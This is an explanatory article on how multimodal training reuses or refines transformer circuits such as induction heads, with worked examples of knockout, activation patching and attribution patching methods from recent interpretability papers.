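# How multimodal training reuses and refines circuits across modalities in transformers

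## Multimodal transformers, circuits and what it means to share one

A multimodal language model accepts images, speech or video as well as text. Each kind of input is called a modality. To build most of these models, developers take a trained text model (the backbone), attach an encoder that turns pictures or sound into vectors, and continue training on data such as captioned images. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) still describes this approach, called late fusion, as the dominant one.

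Before it is trained on images, the backbone already has circuits for tasks such as finding an earlier mention of a name or copying a label from an example. Training on images might leave these circuits unchanged and feed images into them, adjust them, or form new ones beside them. Most of what researchers know about the insides of transformers comes from text, so if the existing circuits carry over, much of that knowledge does too.

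Research on circuits in multimodal models is recent. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) asked in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* whether these models differ fundamentally in mechanism from text-only ones, and described extracting task-specific circuits from them as an open problem. Later that year, in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) extracted such circuits from three image-and-text models.

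### Inside the transformer

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave a now standard description of what happens next. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no computing of its own. The linear projections out of the stream and into it are usually called "reading" and "writing".

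Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position $i$, a head adds

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. A separate calculation produces the shares: the head scores each pair of positions by $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. So one pair of matrices ($W_Q$, $W_K$) determines where a head takes information from, and another pair ($W_V$, $W_O$) determines what it carries over. Training on images could change either pair and leave the other as it was. The heads of a layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up, which is why a researcher can delete one head and keep the rest running.

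The other part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, which determines how strongly it responds to the current stream, and a vector of output weights, which it adds to the stream in proportion to that response. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

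These operations are not specific to text, since a head multiplies vectors by matrices wherever the vectors came from. One stream can also hold several kinds of information. A single head operates on a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or many thousands, so two heads can write to the same token without interfering.

### Three ways to add a modality

The simplest method puts the image into the text sequence. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the LLaVA model, runs an image through the pretrained encoder CLIP and multiplies the resulting features $Z_v$ by a matrix $W$, called the projector, to get $H_v = W Z_v$. These new vectors have the same dimension as word embeddings, and the backbone processes them the same way. Many later models use a small MLP as the projector instead of a matrix.

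*Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes LLaVA's two training stages. The first trains only the projector, using images with captions, and the second trains the projector and the language model together on instructions and responses. *NVLM* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explains this order. A randomly initialised projector would disrupt the language model's weights, so developers freeze the language model at the start. They unfreeze it later because a projector alone has too little capacity for good results on image tasks. The image encoder usually stays frozen in the second stage.

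Cross-attention models keep the image out of the sequence. *Flamingo* (2022) inserts new layers between the layers of a frozen language model, with queries from the text tokens and keys and values from the image features. Visual information thus enters the residual streams of the text tokens. Each new layer has a gate that starts closed, so the combined model initially produces exactly the same outputs as the original one. According to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024), developers typically insert such a block after every four layers of the backbone, which adds about a quarter as many parameters as the backbone has. Training changes these blocks and, in Flamingo, a small module that condenses the image features. The backbone does not change, so closing the gates again restores the original text model.

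Joint training from scratch, or native multimodal training, does not start from an existing text model. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a single decoder receives image patches interleaved with text tokens and learns to predict the next token, with the loss computed on text tokens only. All the decoder's weights learn from both modalities from the first step. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage in adding vision late. "From scratch" refers to the decoder, and the image encoder, if there is one, may already be pretrained. Shukor and colleagues' early-fusion models have no image encoder, while Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, used a pretrained one throughout. They also varied how much text a model processes before its first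 image, which allows joint training to be treated as late fusion with no text-only stage.

Part of the answer follows from these design choices alone. If the backbone is frozen, none of its original heads can change, so anything new must be in the added parts. An unfrozen backbone does change, sometimes enough to shift its scores on text-only benchmarks. On these, the 72-billion-parameter model of Dai and colleagues scored 4.3 points above its backbone, while a comparable model, InternVL2-Llama3-76B, scored 6.7 points below its own. A jointly trained model has no version from before multimodal training to compare it with.

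Some designs prevent text and images from sharing neurons. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trains a decoder with separate MLP neurons for text and image tokens. The model has 2.3 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are active for any one token. Text and images can still share attention heads, and separating the neurons gave better results than using a common set. Shukor and colleagues saw a related effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different blocks of weights. These models learned modality-specific weights, and performance improved significantly.

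### What counts as a circuit

The term "circuit" comes from work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a computational subgraph of a network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. For transformers, Nikankin and colleagues define it more operationally as the smallest set of connected components that performs a task's computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*).

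The measured overlap between two circuits depends on what counts as a component, so readers need to know which definition a figure uses. Nikankin and colleagues define a component as an attention head or a single MLP neuron *at a particular position* in the prompt, so the same head counts as two components if it matters at both the third token and the last. This definition is useful for tracing how information flows, but it is hard to apply when comparing images with text, because no image patch corresponds to the third word of a sentence. For the part of the prompt that holds the picture or its textual equivalent, they therefore ignored position and compared only which heads and neurons took part.

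### Four senses of "shared"

A text circuit and an image circuit can be "shared" in several senses. They share components if the same heads and neurons appear in both. They share a function if they carry out the same step of the task, even with different components. They share a representation if the residual stream encodes the same fact as the same or nearly the same vector in both modalities. They share an origin if both developed from mechanisms that the backbone had before multimodal training.

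In one of Nikankin and colleagues' tasks, the model receives either a list of words ("car", "banana", "flower", "banana") or a picture of those objects, and must answer how many bananas there are. As a toy example, suppose a head C counts words by attending to the matching ones and writing "two" into the last token's residual stream. This would be hard for a real head to do alone, because its attention weights sum to one however many matches there are. In the toy example, each of the four kinds of sharing can occur without the other three.

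Two tasks can share only components. In a hypothetical model trained on text and images together from the first step, deleting head C ruins both tasks. C counts the items in word lists, but on pictures it carries the word "banana" from the question to the last token while other heads do the counting. Its job and what it writes differ between the tasks, and neither job came from a backbone, because the model had none. Olah and colleagues describe something similar in an image classifier, where one neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

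Text and images can share only a function. C still counts words, while image training teaches head D, which previously played no part in counting, to count objects. D writes "two" in a different direction from C, and later layers convert both directions into the answer.

Two heads in the jointly trained model can share only a representation. If the picture includes a label with a printed "2", a head E picks up the numeral and writes exactly the vector that C writes after counting two words. Someone comparing the two streams would find a perfect match, but picking up a numeral is a different operation from counting, a different head does it, and neither head came from a backbone.

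In the oddest case, two circuits share only their origin. Suppose the backbone already had, besides C, a head F that detects whether a list is long or short. The finished model counts words with C and answers questions about pictures using F's rough estimate. Both heads formed during text training.

Real models can share circuits across modalities in one sense but not another. Nikankin and colleagues found that text and image circuits for the same task had on average only 18% of their components in common. Yet the parts that process the question and produce the answer could be swapped between the two circuits with little loss, so they serve the same function with largely different components. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) reports that in frozen language models, image and text tokens lie in different regions of the vector space but activate similar weights. Here the components coincide,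 and they must come from the language model because it was not retrained, but the representations differ. A paper that reports low overlap and a paper that traces an image circuit to the language model could therefore both be right about the same network.

### Inherited, refined or new

Comparing a model before and after training can test whether a circuit is shared in the sense of origin. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) built *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* around such comparisons. They trained small two-layer transformers on one synthetic modality (the primary modality, M1), added another (the secondary modality, M2) through a projector, and tracked the same attention patterns through both stages. They also ranked the heads of a full-size model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, against those of its text-only backbone.

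Three outcomes are possible for a circuit that the backbone already has:

- Multimodal training leaves it unchanged. The same heads should then do the job before and after, with the same attention patterns and the same damage when a researcher removes them, and any gain on images should come from the projector or the encoder.
- Training refines it. The same heads should do the job, but something measurable about them, such as how much attention goes to the correct label, should shift as accuracy on the new modality rises.
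- Training builds a new one for the new modality. The heads on which image answers depend should then have had no comparable role in the backbone, and the model should be able to lose the old heads without losing its image answers.

Performance figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Liew and colleagues estimated how much a token of text training is worth for a model's later loss on image data. A text token was worth about 1.34 tokens of web documents with pictures, but only about 0.013 tokens of short image captions. Captions may need circuits that the backbone lacks, or the circuits may all be there and the loss may mostly reflect visual recognition and the clipped style of web captions, which no amount of ordinary text would teach. Finding out requires measuring the components themselves.

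Testing whether a circuit is unchanged after multimodal training requires a tolerance, because any further training moves the weights, even training on more text. Ideally, the test also includes a control, which is the same backbone trained on an equal amount of extra text. A circuit may also change only in part. For example, one head of an induction pair could stay the same while the other shifts.

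In a model that uses a projector, multimodal training adds no heads to the decoder, so a "new" circuit can only consist of existing heads in new roles. If a head like F goes from tracking the length of lists to counting objects, whether it is refined or new depends on how different those two roles are. To judge that, a researcher has to find out what the head did in the backbone on tasks other than the one under study.

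## How the induction circuit works with one and two modalities

The induction circuit finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. This rule does not depend on what the tokens are, so in principle the same two heads could apply it to words, images or sounds. In practice, whether they can depends on which positions the heads attend to and what they compare there.

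### Pairs: one modality

Researchers usually study the circuit on a small classification task. The prompt lists items with their labels and ends with an item that has no label:

item, label, item, label, ..., query

The prompt lists items, each followed by its label, and ends with a query item. At least one earlier item belongs to the same class as the query, and the model must output that item's label. In "ball dax key wug key", for example, the right answer is "wug". The labels are nonsense words, so the model cannot have memorised the answer. Solving the task from the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

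One head cannot do this alone. To copy "wug", a head at the last position must attend to "wug" *because* "key" came before it. But a head scores two positions by their residual streams, and at first the stream at "wug" contains no information about "key". A head in an earlier layer has to add that information.

This is the job of the previous-token head. At position $j$ it puts nearly all its attention on position $j-1$ and copies what it finds. If $P$ stands for this head's product $W_O W_V$, the stream afterwards is

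$$y_j \approx x_j + P\,x_{j-1}$$

The stream at "wug" now holds both "wug" and "key", in separate subspaces. In a later layer, the induction head scores the query's position $q$ against every position up to and including its own. The part of the score that matters is

$$s_{qj} \approx x_q^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, P\, x_{j-1}$$

This compares the query with the token *before* position $j$, so a label scores highly if its item matches the query. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head feeds into the keys of another. The induction head then adds $\sum_j A_{qj} W_O W_V\, y_j$ to the query's stream, where $A_{qj}$ are the resulting attention shares. To copy the label, $W_O W_V$ must extract it from $y_j$ without the item and write it in a form that raises the label's logit.

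Here is the example with made-up scores. In the first layer, suppose "wug" gives a score of 4 to the position before it and 0 to the three others it can attend to (the first two tokens and itself). The preceding "key" then gets $e^4/(e^4+3)$, or 95% of the attention. Treating that as all of it, the induction head might behave as follows:

| Position | Token | Copied from the position before | Score | Attention from the query |
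|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ball | nothing | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | dax | ball | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | key | dax | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | wug | key | 4 | 0.93 |
| 5 | key (query) | wug | 0 | 0.02 |

The earlier "key" at position 3 gets almost no attention, although it is the same word as the query. Only the copied information counts.

Trained heads follow this pattern only approximately. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the attention patterns in a two-layer text model with idealised ones. Making the previous-token head attend only to the preceding token preserved 99% of its effect on the loss. Making the induction head attend only to exact matches and the first token preserved about 65% of its effect, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%. Some of the rest may come from looser matching, which images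 need because two photographs of a key never produce exactly the same vector. In a 40-layer text model, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that matched by category, such as "a month and an animal", and put about 65% of its attention on lines of the matching category.

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of another way to build the circuit, in which an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and fetches their position, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one. This method requires position information in the residual stream. It is not available in the many recent models that use rotary position encoding, which puts position information only in the attention scores.

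### Triplets: two modalities

Huang and colleagues extend the task by putting an item from each modality before a shared label:

M1 item, M2 item, label, ..., M1 query, M2 query

The model answers at the last position. If M1 is words and M2 is pictures, the example becomes the word "ball", a picture of a ball, "dax", the word "key", a picture of a key, "wug", the word "key", and another picture of a key.

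During training on M1 alone, a word came just before each label. With two modalities, a picture comes between the word and the label. The circuit therefore cannot both keep attending to the same position and keep comparing words.

Suppose the previous-token head keeps an offset of one, so "wug" still attends to the position before it. The formula for $s_{qj}$ does not change, but $x_q$ and $x_{j-1}$ are now both pictures. The product $W_Q^T W_K P$ was learned by comparing words and must now distinguish pictures. Either the projector has to map pictures to vectors that the existing matrices can separate, or the matrices have to change.

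With an offset of two, "wug" attends to the word "key" instead. The circuit can then go on comparing words with words, but the last position holds a picture, so a head must first copy the query word there from the position before. The score becomes

$$s_{qj} \approx (P\,x_{q-1})^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, (R\,x_{j-2})$$

where $R$ is the product $W_O W_V$ of a head that attends two positions back. The comparison is an old one, but the labels need a new attention pattern, and the induction head has to take its query from copied information.

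The two offsets differ in what further training has to improve. Suppose the offset is one and a poorly trained projector gives all pictures similar vectors. The induction head might score "wug" at 4, "dax" at 3.5 and the other six positions at 0. "Wug" then gets 58% of the attention and "dax" 35%. If training makes the pictures distinct and the score of "dax" drops to 0, the share of "wug" rises to 89%, while the previous-token head behaves as before. With the offset of two, the words alone could produce that 89%, and swapping the pictures would not affect it.

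Making pictures and words identical would also cause a problem. A previous-token head that works at every position also copies the word "key" into the positions of both key pictures. If the projector gave a picture of a key the same vector as the word, the query picture would match those two positions as strongly as it matches "wug". With a score of 4 for each of the three, the share of attention on "wug" would fall to about a third. Alignment therefore helps this circuit only up to a point, unless the previous-token head learns to act only on labels.

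A model can also use both offsets, because their scores are added together. The first-layer head in one of Elhage and colleagues' text models attended mainly to the preceding token, but also somewhat to the current token and the token two back. Huang and colleagues consider an offset of one the simplest pattern to learn when the M2 item is next to the label, and they conclude that their trained models keep it.

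### Four measures of the circuit

To follow the circuit during training, Huang and colleagues define four progress measures. Write $\mathrm{Attn}_m(i \to j)$ for the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ in layer $m$, and number the $L$ positions from 0. Previous-token head strength is the average attention to the position just before:

$$\mathrm{PHStrength}_m^{(1)} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} \mathrm{Attn}_m(i \to i-1)$$

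$\mathrm{PHStrength}_m^{(2)}$ does the same for the position two back. Both measures average over all positions, although the task requires this attention mainly at the labels. With eight examples in the prompt, a head that attends to the preceding position at every label and nowhere else scores 8/16, or 0.5, on pairs but only 8/25, or 0.32, on triplets, even though it performs its function equally well. $\mathrm{PHStrength}_m^{(2)}$ also counts attention unrelated to the task, such as attention from a picture to the label of the previous example.

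Neither version measures what the head copies or whether the induction head can use it. In models with more than two layers, both versions can also miss a word that reaches the label in two steps. One head can copy the word into the picture's position, and a later head can copy it from there to the label, without any head attending two positions back. Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a virtual attention head, and suggest that it may explain why they rarely saw heads with an offset of two.

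Induction head strength measures attention from the last position, $t$, to the correct labels:

$$\mathrm{IndStrength}_m = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{P}} \mathrm{Attn}_m(t \to j)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ contains the label positions of all examples in the query's class. In the picture example, IndStrength rises from 0.58 to 0.89. IndStrength measures attention but not copying, and a head can score high on one and low on the other. Olsson and colleagues require both of an induction head. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, it must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence *and* raise that token's logit. One head in their 40-layer model, which helps with translation, scored 0.85 for attention but only 0.20 for copying, probably because later layers process its output further.

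Dividing by $|\mathcal{P}|$ also makes raw scores not comparable between prompts with different numbers of matching examples. Attention shares sum to one, so if four examples belong to the query's class, even a perfect head cannot score above 0.25. Four is Huang and colleagues' default in the two-modality setting.

Target label association adds up the attention to all label positions $\mathcal{Y}$, right or wrong:

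$$\mathrm{TLA}_m = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{Y}} \mathrm{Attn}_m(t \to j)$$

This measure shows whether a head picks out labels at all, but not whether it picks the right one. In the picture example, the measure starts at 0.94, when the head does not yet distinguish the two pictures, and ends at 0.90.

Context-label accuracy ignores attention and looks only at the answer $\hat{y}$:

$$\mathrm{CLA} = \Pr\left(\hat{y} \in \{y_1, \ldots, y_N\}\right)$$

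A model that always guesses a random label from the prompt has a CLA of 1, so a model can have a high CLA without a working induction head.

Despite these gaps, the measures track performance well in one modality. Across Huang and colleagues' training runs on M1, PHStrength in the first layer and IndStrength in the second together predicted in-context accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.91. This result supports using the measures to follow the circuit's development, but showing that the heads cause the answers requires an intervention.

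### How the circuit forms in one modality

In text models, the circuit appears suddenly. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. None of this happened in one-layer models.

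A change to the architecture made the link more convincing. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. This supplies by design what a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide. One-layer models then did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. For large models the evidence was weaker: Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from them, and had only about 15 snapshots of each. They also allow that the jump may mark the point where layers learn to work together in general, which would produce other circuits besides this one.

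*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) examines why the change is so abrupt. The items were images of handwritten characters that a frozen image encoder had turned into vectors, so the circuit can form on pictures without any text training. Each prompt had two labelled characters and a query, with labels drawn at random from five. The two-layer models first got stuck at 50% accuracy, choosing between the two labels in the prompt, and then rose quickly to 99.99%. At 50% accuracy, the model already has a CLA near 1. Singh and colleagues measured induction strength as attention to the correct label minus attention to the incorrect one, so a head that divides its attention evenly between them scores zero.

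To find out which parts held training up, they clamped activations, which means fixing part of the computation at its ideal values from the first training step and letting the rest learn. A toy model shows the idea. Suppose a network must learn a product $abc$, with all three factors starting near zero. The gradient for each factor contains the other two, so at first nothing moves. If $b$ and $c$ already have their final values, $a$ improves smoothly from the start. A part of the circuit that still shows a plateau and a sudden drop when everything else is clamped must itself contain several parts. Singh and colleagues applied this to a network with one active head in the second layer:

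| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the preceding token | Everything else | Similar |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Small plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
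| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth |

They concluded that three sub-circuits have to develop together: the previous-token head, the query-key match, and the copying of the label. Earlier work had focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy. More classes of items slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. In Huang and colleagues' setup, M2 brings new items but takes its labels from M1's, so these results suggest that when a model adds this modality, copying should carry over and matching should need training.

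Singh and colleagues also found a lot of redundancy. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other made almost no difference. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and so did the other heads together without it. Several previous-token heads fed several induction heads. A head may therefore be part of the circuit even if removing it does no damage.

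Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduce the process to three numbers. Their model has two attention layers with one head each and keeps each head's output in separate dimensions instead of adding it to the stream. Its weights could in principle move in $28D^2$ directions, where $D$ is the size of an item vector. They prove that training uses only 19 of these, provided that the weights start at zero, each step averages over all possible data, and rotating the vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged. In ordinary training runs, only three of the 19 grew large:

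- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to its own item.
- $\beta$ makes the query attend to the label with the matching item.
- $\gamma$ outputs the label that the second head retrieves.

Training these three alone gave nearly the same curves, slightly faster.

The proof about timing needs stronger assumptions, including that only these three numbers can change and that all items and labels are orthogonal. Under these assumptions, $\gamma$ always passes the threshold of one half first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. An untrained head returns the average of everything in the prompt. With $N$ pairs, the right label's share of that average is proportional to $1/N$, so the gradient toward outputting it is weak and $\gamma$ takes time proportional to $N$. To learn $\beta$, the second head must match on items that the untrained first head also retrieves only weakly. These two effects multiply, so the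 gradient shrinks as $1/N^2$ and the time grows as $N^2$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned, $\alpha$ has a strong gradient and is learned quickly. For long prompts, doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples the time until the circuit works. Singh and colleagues' plateau fits this order, since their models learned to output one of the labels in the prompt before they learned to pick the right one.

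Muşat and colleagues' result covers pairs and a model that starts from zero. Triplets add a token to every example, which should dilute the average further. But a decoder with a working circuit for M1 already has all three parts, so the slow stage in which each part's progress depends on the others need not happen again.

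## Tests for shared and modality-specific components

Researchers mainly use six tests to find out whether text and images share a circuit, each comparing two conditions. Comparing text prompts with image prompts in one model shows whether the modalities use the same components. Comparing a backbone with the multimodal model built from it helps show where those components came from.

### Ranking heads and comparing the top sets

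The test that needs the least compute scores every attention head on an attention pattern in each condition, then counts how many of the top heads are the same. Huang and colleagues ranked the heads of Qwen2.5-VL-3B by PHStrength and IndStrength on 16 prompts with images, then ranked the heads of its text-only backbone on 50 prompts in which a name replaced each image.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, ranked heads by how much attention the question pays to the evidence for its answer. If $q$ is the set of question tokens and $G$ the set of tokens that contain the evidence, head $h$ scores

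$$S_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\sum_{j \in G} A^h_{tj}$$

This sum favours long evidence. In a prompt of 8,000 tokens, a head that attends to every token equally scores 0.025 on an image of 200 tokens but only 0.00125 on a sentence of 10. Li and colleagues therefore replace the question with "N/A", recompute the score and subtract it from the original, which brings this head's score to zero for both. PHStrength has a related problem in prompts with images, where most positions are usually patches. A head can rank high by attending from each patch to the one before it, regardless of what it does at the labels.

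Some overlap occurs by chance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has 36 layers of 16 heads, or 576 heads. If a researcher picked 10 of these at random, the number that also appear in a given top 20 would on average be

$$\frac{10 \times 20}{576} \approx 0.35$$

Three or more would coincide by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Huang and colleagues found seven for previous-token heads, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

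The calculation assumes that any of the 576 heads could have made either list, but often fewer can. Li and colleagues ranked only some of the heads in the Gemma3 models because the others use sliding-window attention and cannot reach distant evidence. If only 96 of the 576 heads were candidates, the expected overlap would rise to 10 × 20 / 96, or 2.1, and the lists would share three or more heads about 35% of the time. Seven shared heads would still be very unlikely, at about 0.05%. Percentage overlap also depends on the number of candidates. Two random top-5% sets share 5% of their heads on average if every head is a candidate, but 20% if only a quarter are.

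Perfect overlap is also unrealistic. When Li and colleagues ranked heads on separate sets of 20 examples of the same task, the top sets shared 85% to 98% of their heads, and most of the disagreement came from heads close to the cutoff. Prompt length had a larger effect, with the top sets at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens sharing only 60% to 76% of their heads, depending on the task. Images often take more tokens than the words that replace them, so comparing image prompts with shorter text prompts can show a difference caused by length rather than modality.

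Even a real overlap in attention does not show that the heads affect the answer, because a head can attend to a label without copying it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call attention scores a proxy. The best solution is to use the ranking only to choose candidate heads, then intervene on those heads to test whether they affect the answer.

### Knocking heads out

In a knockout experiment, researchers replace the output of chosen components and measure how much worse the model performs. To test whether text and images share attention heads, they knock out the heads selected on text and measure accuracy on images, then do the reverse. If accuracy falls on both tasks but not on an unrelated one, the two modalities probably depend on the same heads.

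The result depends on what replaces the output. Suppose that on every prompt a head adds a value near 5 in some direction, 4.5 if the answer is "two" and 5.5 if it is "three". There are three common choices:

- Zero replacement removes the whole contribution. The stream shifts by about 5, although only the difference between 4.5 and 5.5 carried information about the answer. Later layers have learned to expect a value near 5, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to counting.
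- Mean replacement inserts the head's average over many prompts, here 5. The stream shifts by only 0.5, and the information is gone.
- Counterfactual replacement inserts the value from a matched prompt with a different answer. If the answer is "two", the head now adds 5.5, which pushes the model towards "three". Whatever the two prompts have in common stays in place.

Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used zero replacement, which is the simplest but also the most likely to cause collateral damage. Controls show how large that damage can be. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Li and colleagues knocked out the 58 heads that ranked highest for finding an image in a long context, and compared this with knocking out 58 random heads:

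| Heads knocked out | Image-retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| 58 random heads | 35.7% |
| 58 random heads from the same layers as the selected ones | 22.8% |
| The 58 selected heads | 0.0% |

Removing any 58 heads from those layers lowered accuracy by about 32 points. Only the remaining 23 points are specific to the selected heads, so without the layer-matched control their effect would look more than twice as large. The model also chose from a set of candidate images, so random guessing would sometimes be right. An accuracy of zero therefore suggests that removing heads impaired the model's ability to answer at all, as well as its ability to find the image. Removing more heads makes this worse. On questions about long documents, removing the top 5% of heads led to repetitive output in 6% of answers, and removing the top 10% led to it in 28%.

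A narrower intervention leaves the heads running and blocks only their attention from the question and answer tokens to the evidence tokens. When Li and colleagues did this to the same number of top-ranked heads, image retrieval again fell to zero, and text retrieval fell from 100% to 21%. This supports more strongly the idea that the heads fetch information from the evidence tokens, since everything else they do stays intact. But the method requires knowing which tokens hold the evidence. The equivalent control would block the same paths in random heads.

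Li and colleagues found much weaker effects when they removed the heads only while the model was writing its answer. Much of the retrieval had already happened while the model processed the prompt.

Small tests add uncertainty. Huang and colleagues knocked out heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tested it on 50 questions, on which the intact model scored 0.74. With that few questions, the standard error is about 0.06, so a drop of a few percentage points is weak evidence of an effect. They also don't report a control that knocks out random heads.

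A knockout that has little effect can be just as misleading. If two heads do the same job, as the redundant induction heads in Singh and colleagues' small transformers did, removing either one changes little, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Researchers can instead remove whole groups of heads, as Li and colleagues did, but they have to guess the right group. Activation patching is a better option because it can restore a component as well as remove it.

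### Activation patching

Activation patching starts from two runs. In the counting task, a clean prompt might show two bananas and a corrupted prompt three. The researcher repeats the corrupted run, but gives one component the activation that it had in the clean run. Let LD be the logit of "two" minus the logit of "three". The component's indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}$$

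Dividing the change in LD from patching by the total effect, $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}$, gives the share of the difference that the component restores. If LD is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the component restores half.

A large patching effect shows that the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The component may not have computed this information, because a head that only passes the count along can have the same effect as the head that computed it. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, used two controls. Patching a run with its own activation should change nothing, and patching in an activation from an unrelated prompt should have a smaller effect than patching in one from the matching prompt.

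Restoring components one at a time can reveal duplicates that single knockouts miss, because either duplicate can bring back the answer by itself. However, two steps of a chain, where one component works only on the output of the other, can look the same. Suppose the answer's score is 1 when the information gets through and 0 when it does not:

| Intervention | Two duplicates | Two steps of a chain |
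|---|---|---|
| Knock out one | 1 | 0 |
| Knock out both | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupt the input, restore one | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupt the input, restore both | 1 | 1 |

In both columns, restoring the two components together has half the effect of restoring each alone and adding the results, so only the single knockout distinguishes duplicate components from components in a chain.

The main result on redundancy in multimodal models comes from *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They patched five models on questions about whether an object was in a picture, and identified one group of components that supports correct answers and another that promotes false reports of objects. For each group, they divided the effect of restoring all the components at once by the sum of the individual effects, ignoring signs. The ratio ranged from 0.07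 to 0.69, with a mean of 0.32, and they concluded that the components are strongly redundant.

That may well be right, but the ratio cannot establish it. Each component is a whole attention or MLP block, and blocks at different depths feed into one another, so some may form chains. Effects with opposite signs also cancel when the components are restored together, which lowers the ratio further. In the group that supports correct answers, only 61% to 83% of the individual effects were positive even when the model answered correctly. A low ratio is therefore a good reason to distrust single knockouts, but it does not show how many components are duplicates.

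Patching can also cross modalities. A researcher can copy the last token's residual stream from a text prompt whose answer is "two" into an image prompt whose answer is "three". If the model then answers "two", its later layers can use a text representation while processing an image. This tests for a shared representation, provided the copy comes from a middle layer. Close to the output, the stream already encodes the word "two", so the patch would work even if the model's representations of text and images had nothing else in common.

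### Estimating patching effects with gradients

Testing every component separately often takes too much compute. A decoder with 30 layers of 10,000 neurons each has 300,000 neurons, which a 300-token prompt turns into 90 million components if each position counts separately. Nikankin and colleagues therefore use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each replacement from the slope of LD.

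Let $a_u$ be the activation of component $u$ on a prompt, and $a'_u$ its activation on a counterfactual prompt with a different answer. The simplest estimate of how replacing $a_u$ with $a'_u$ changes LD is the difference $a'_u - a_u$ times the slope of LD at $a_u$. This fails when LD has levelled off. Suppose LD rises by 4 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If $a_u = 2$ and $a'_u = 0$, the replacement lowers LD by 4, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

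Integrated gradients average the slope at several points between the two prompts. With $e$ and $e'$ as the input embeddings of the original and the counterfactual, the estimate becomes

$$E_u = \left|\,(a'_u - a_u)\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left.\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a_u}\right|_{\,e' + \frac{i}{k}(e - e')}\,\right|$$

Nikankin and colleagues use $k = 5$. In the example, if the activation changes in proportion to the embeddings, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes there are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.6. The estimate is therefore 3.2, compared with a true effect of 4. Five passes through the model cover all components, however many there are.

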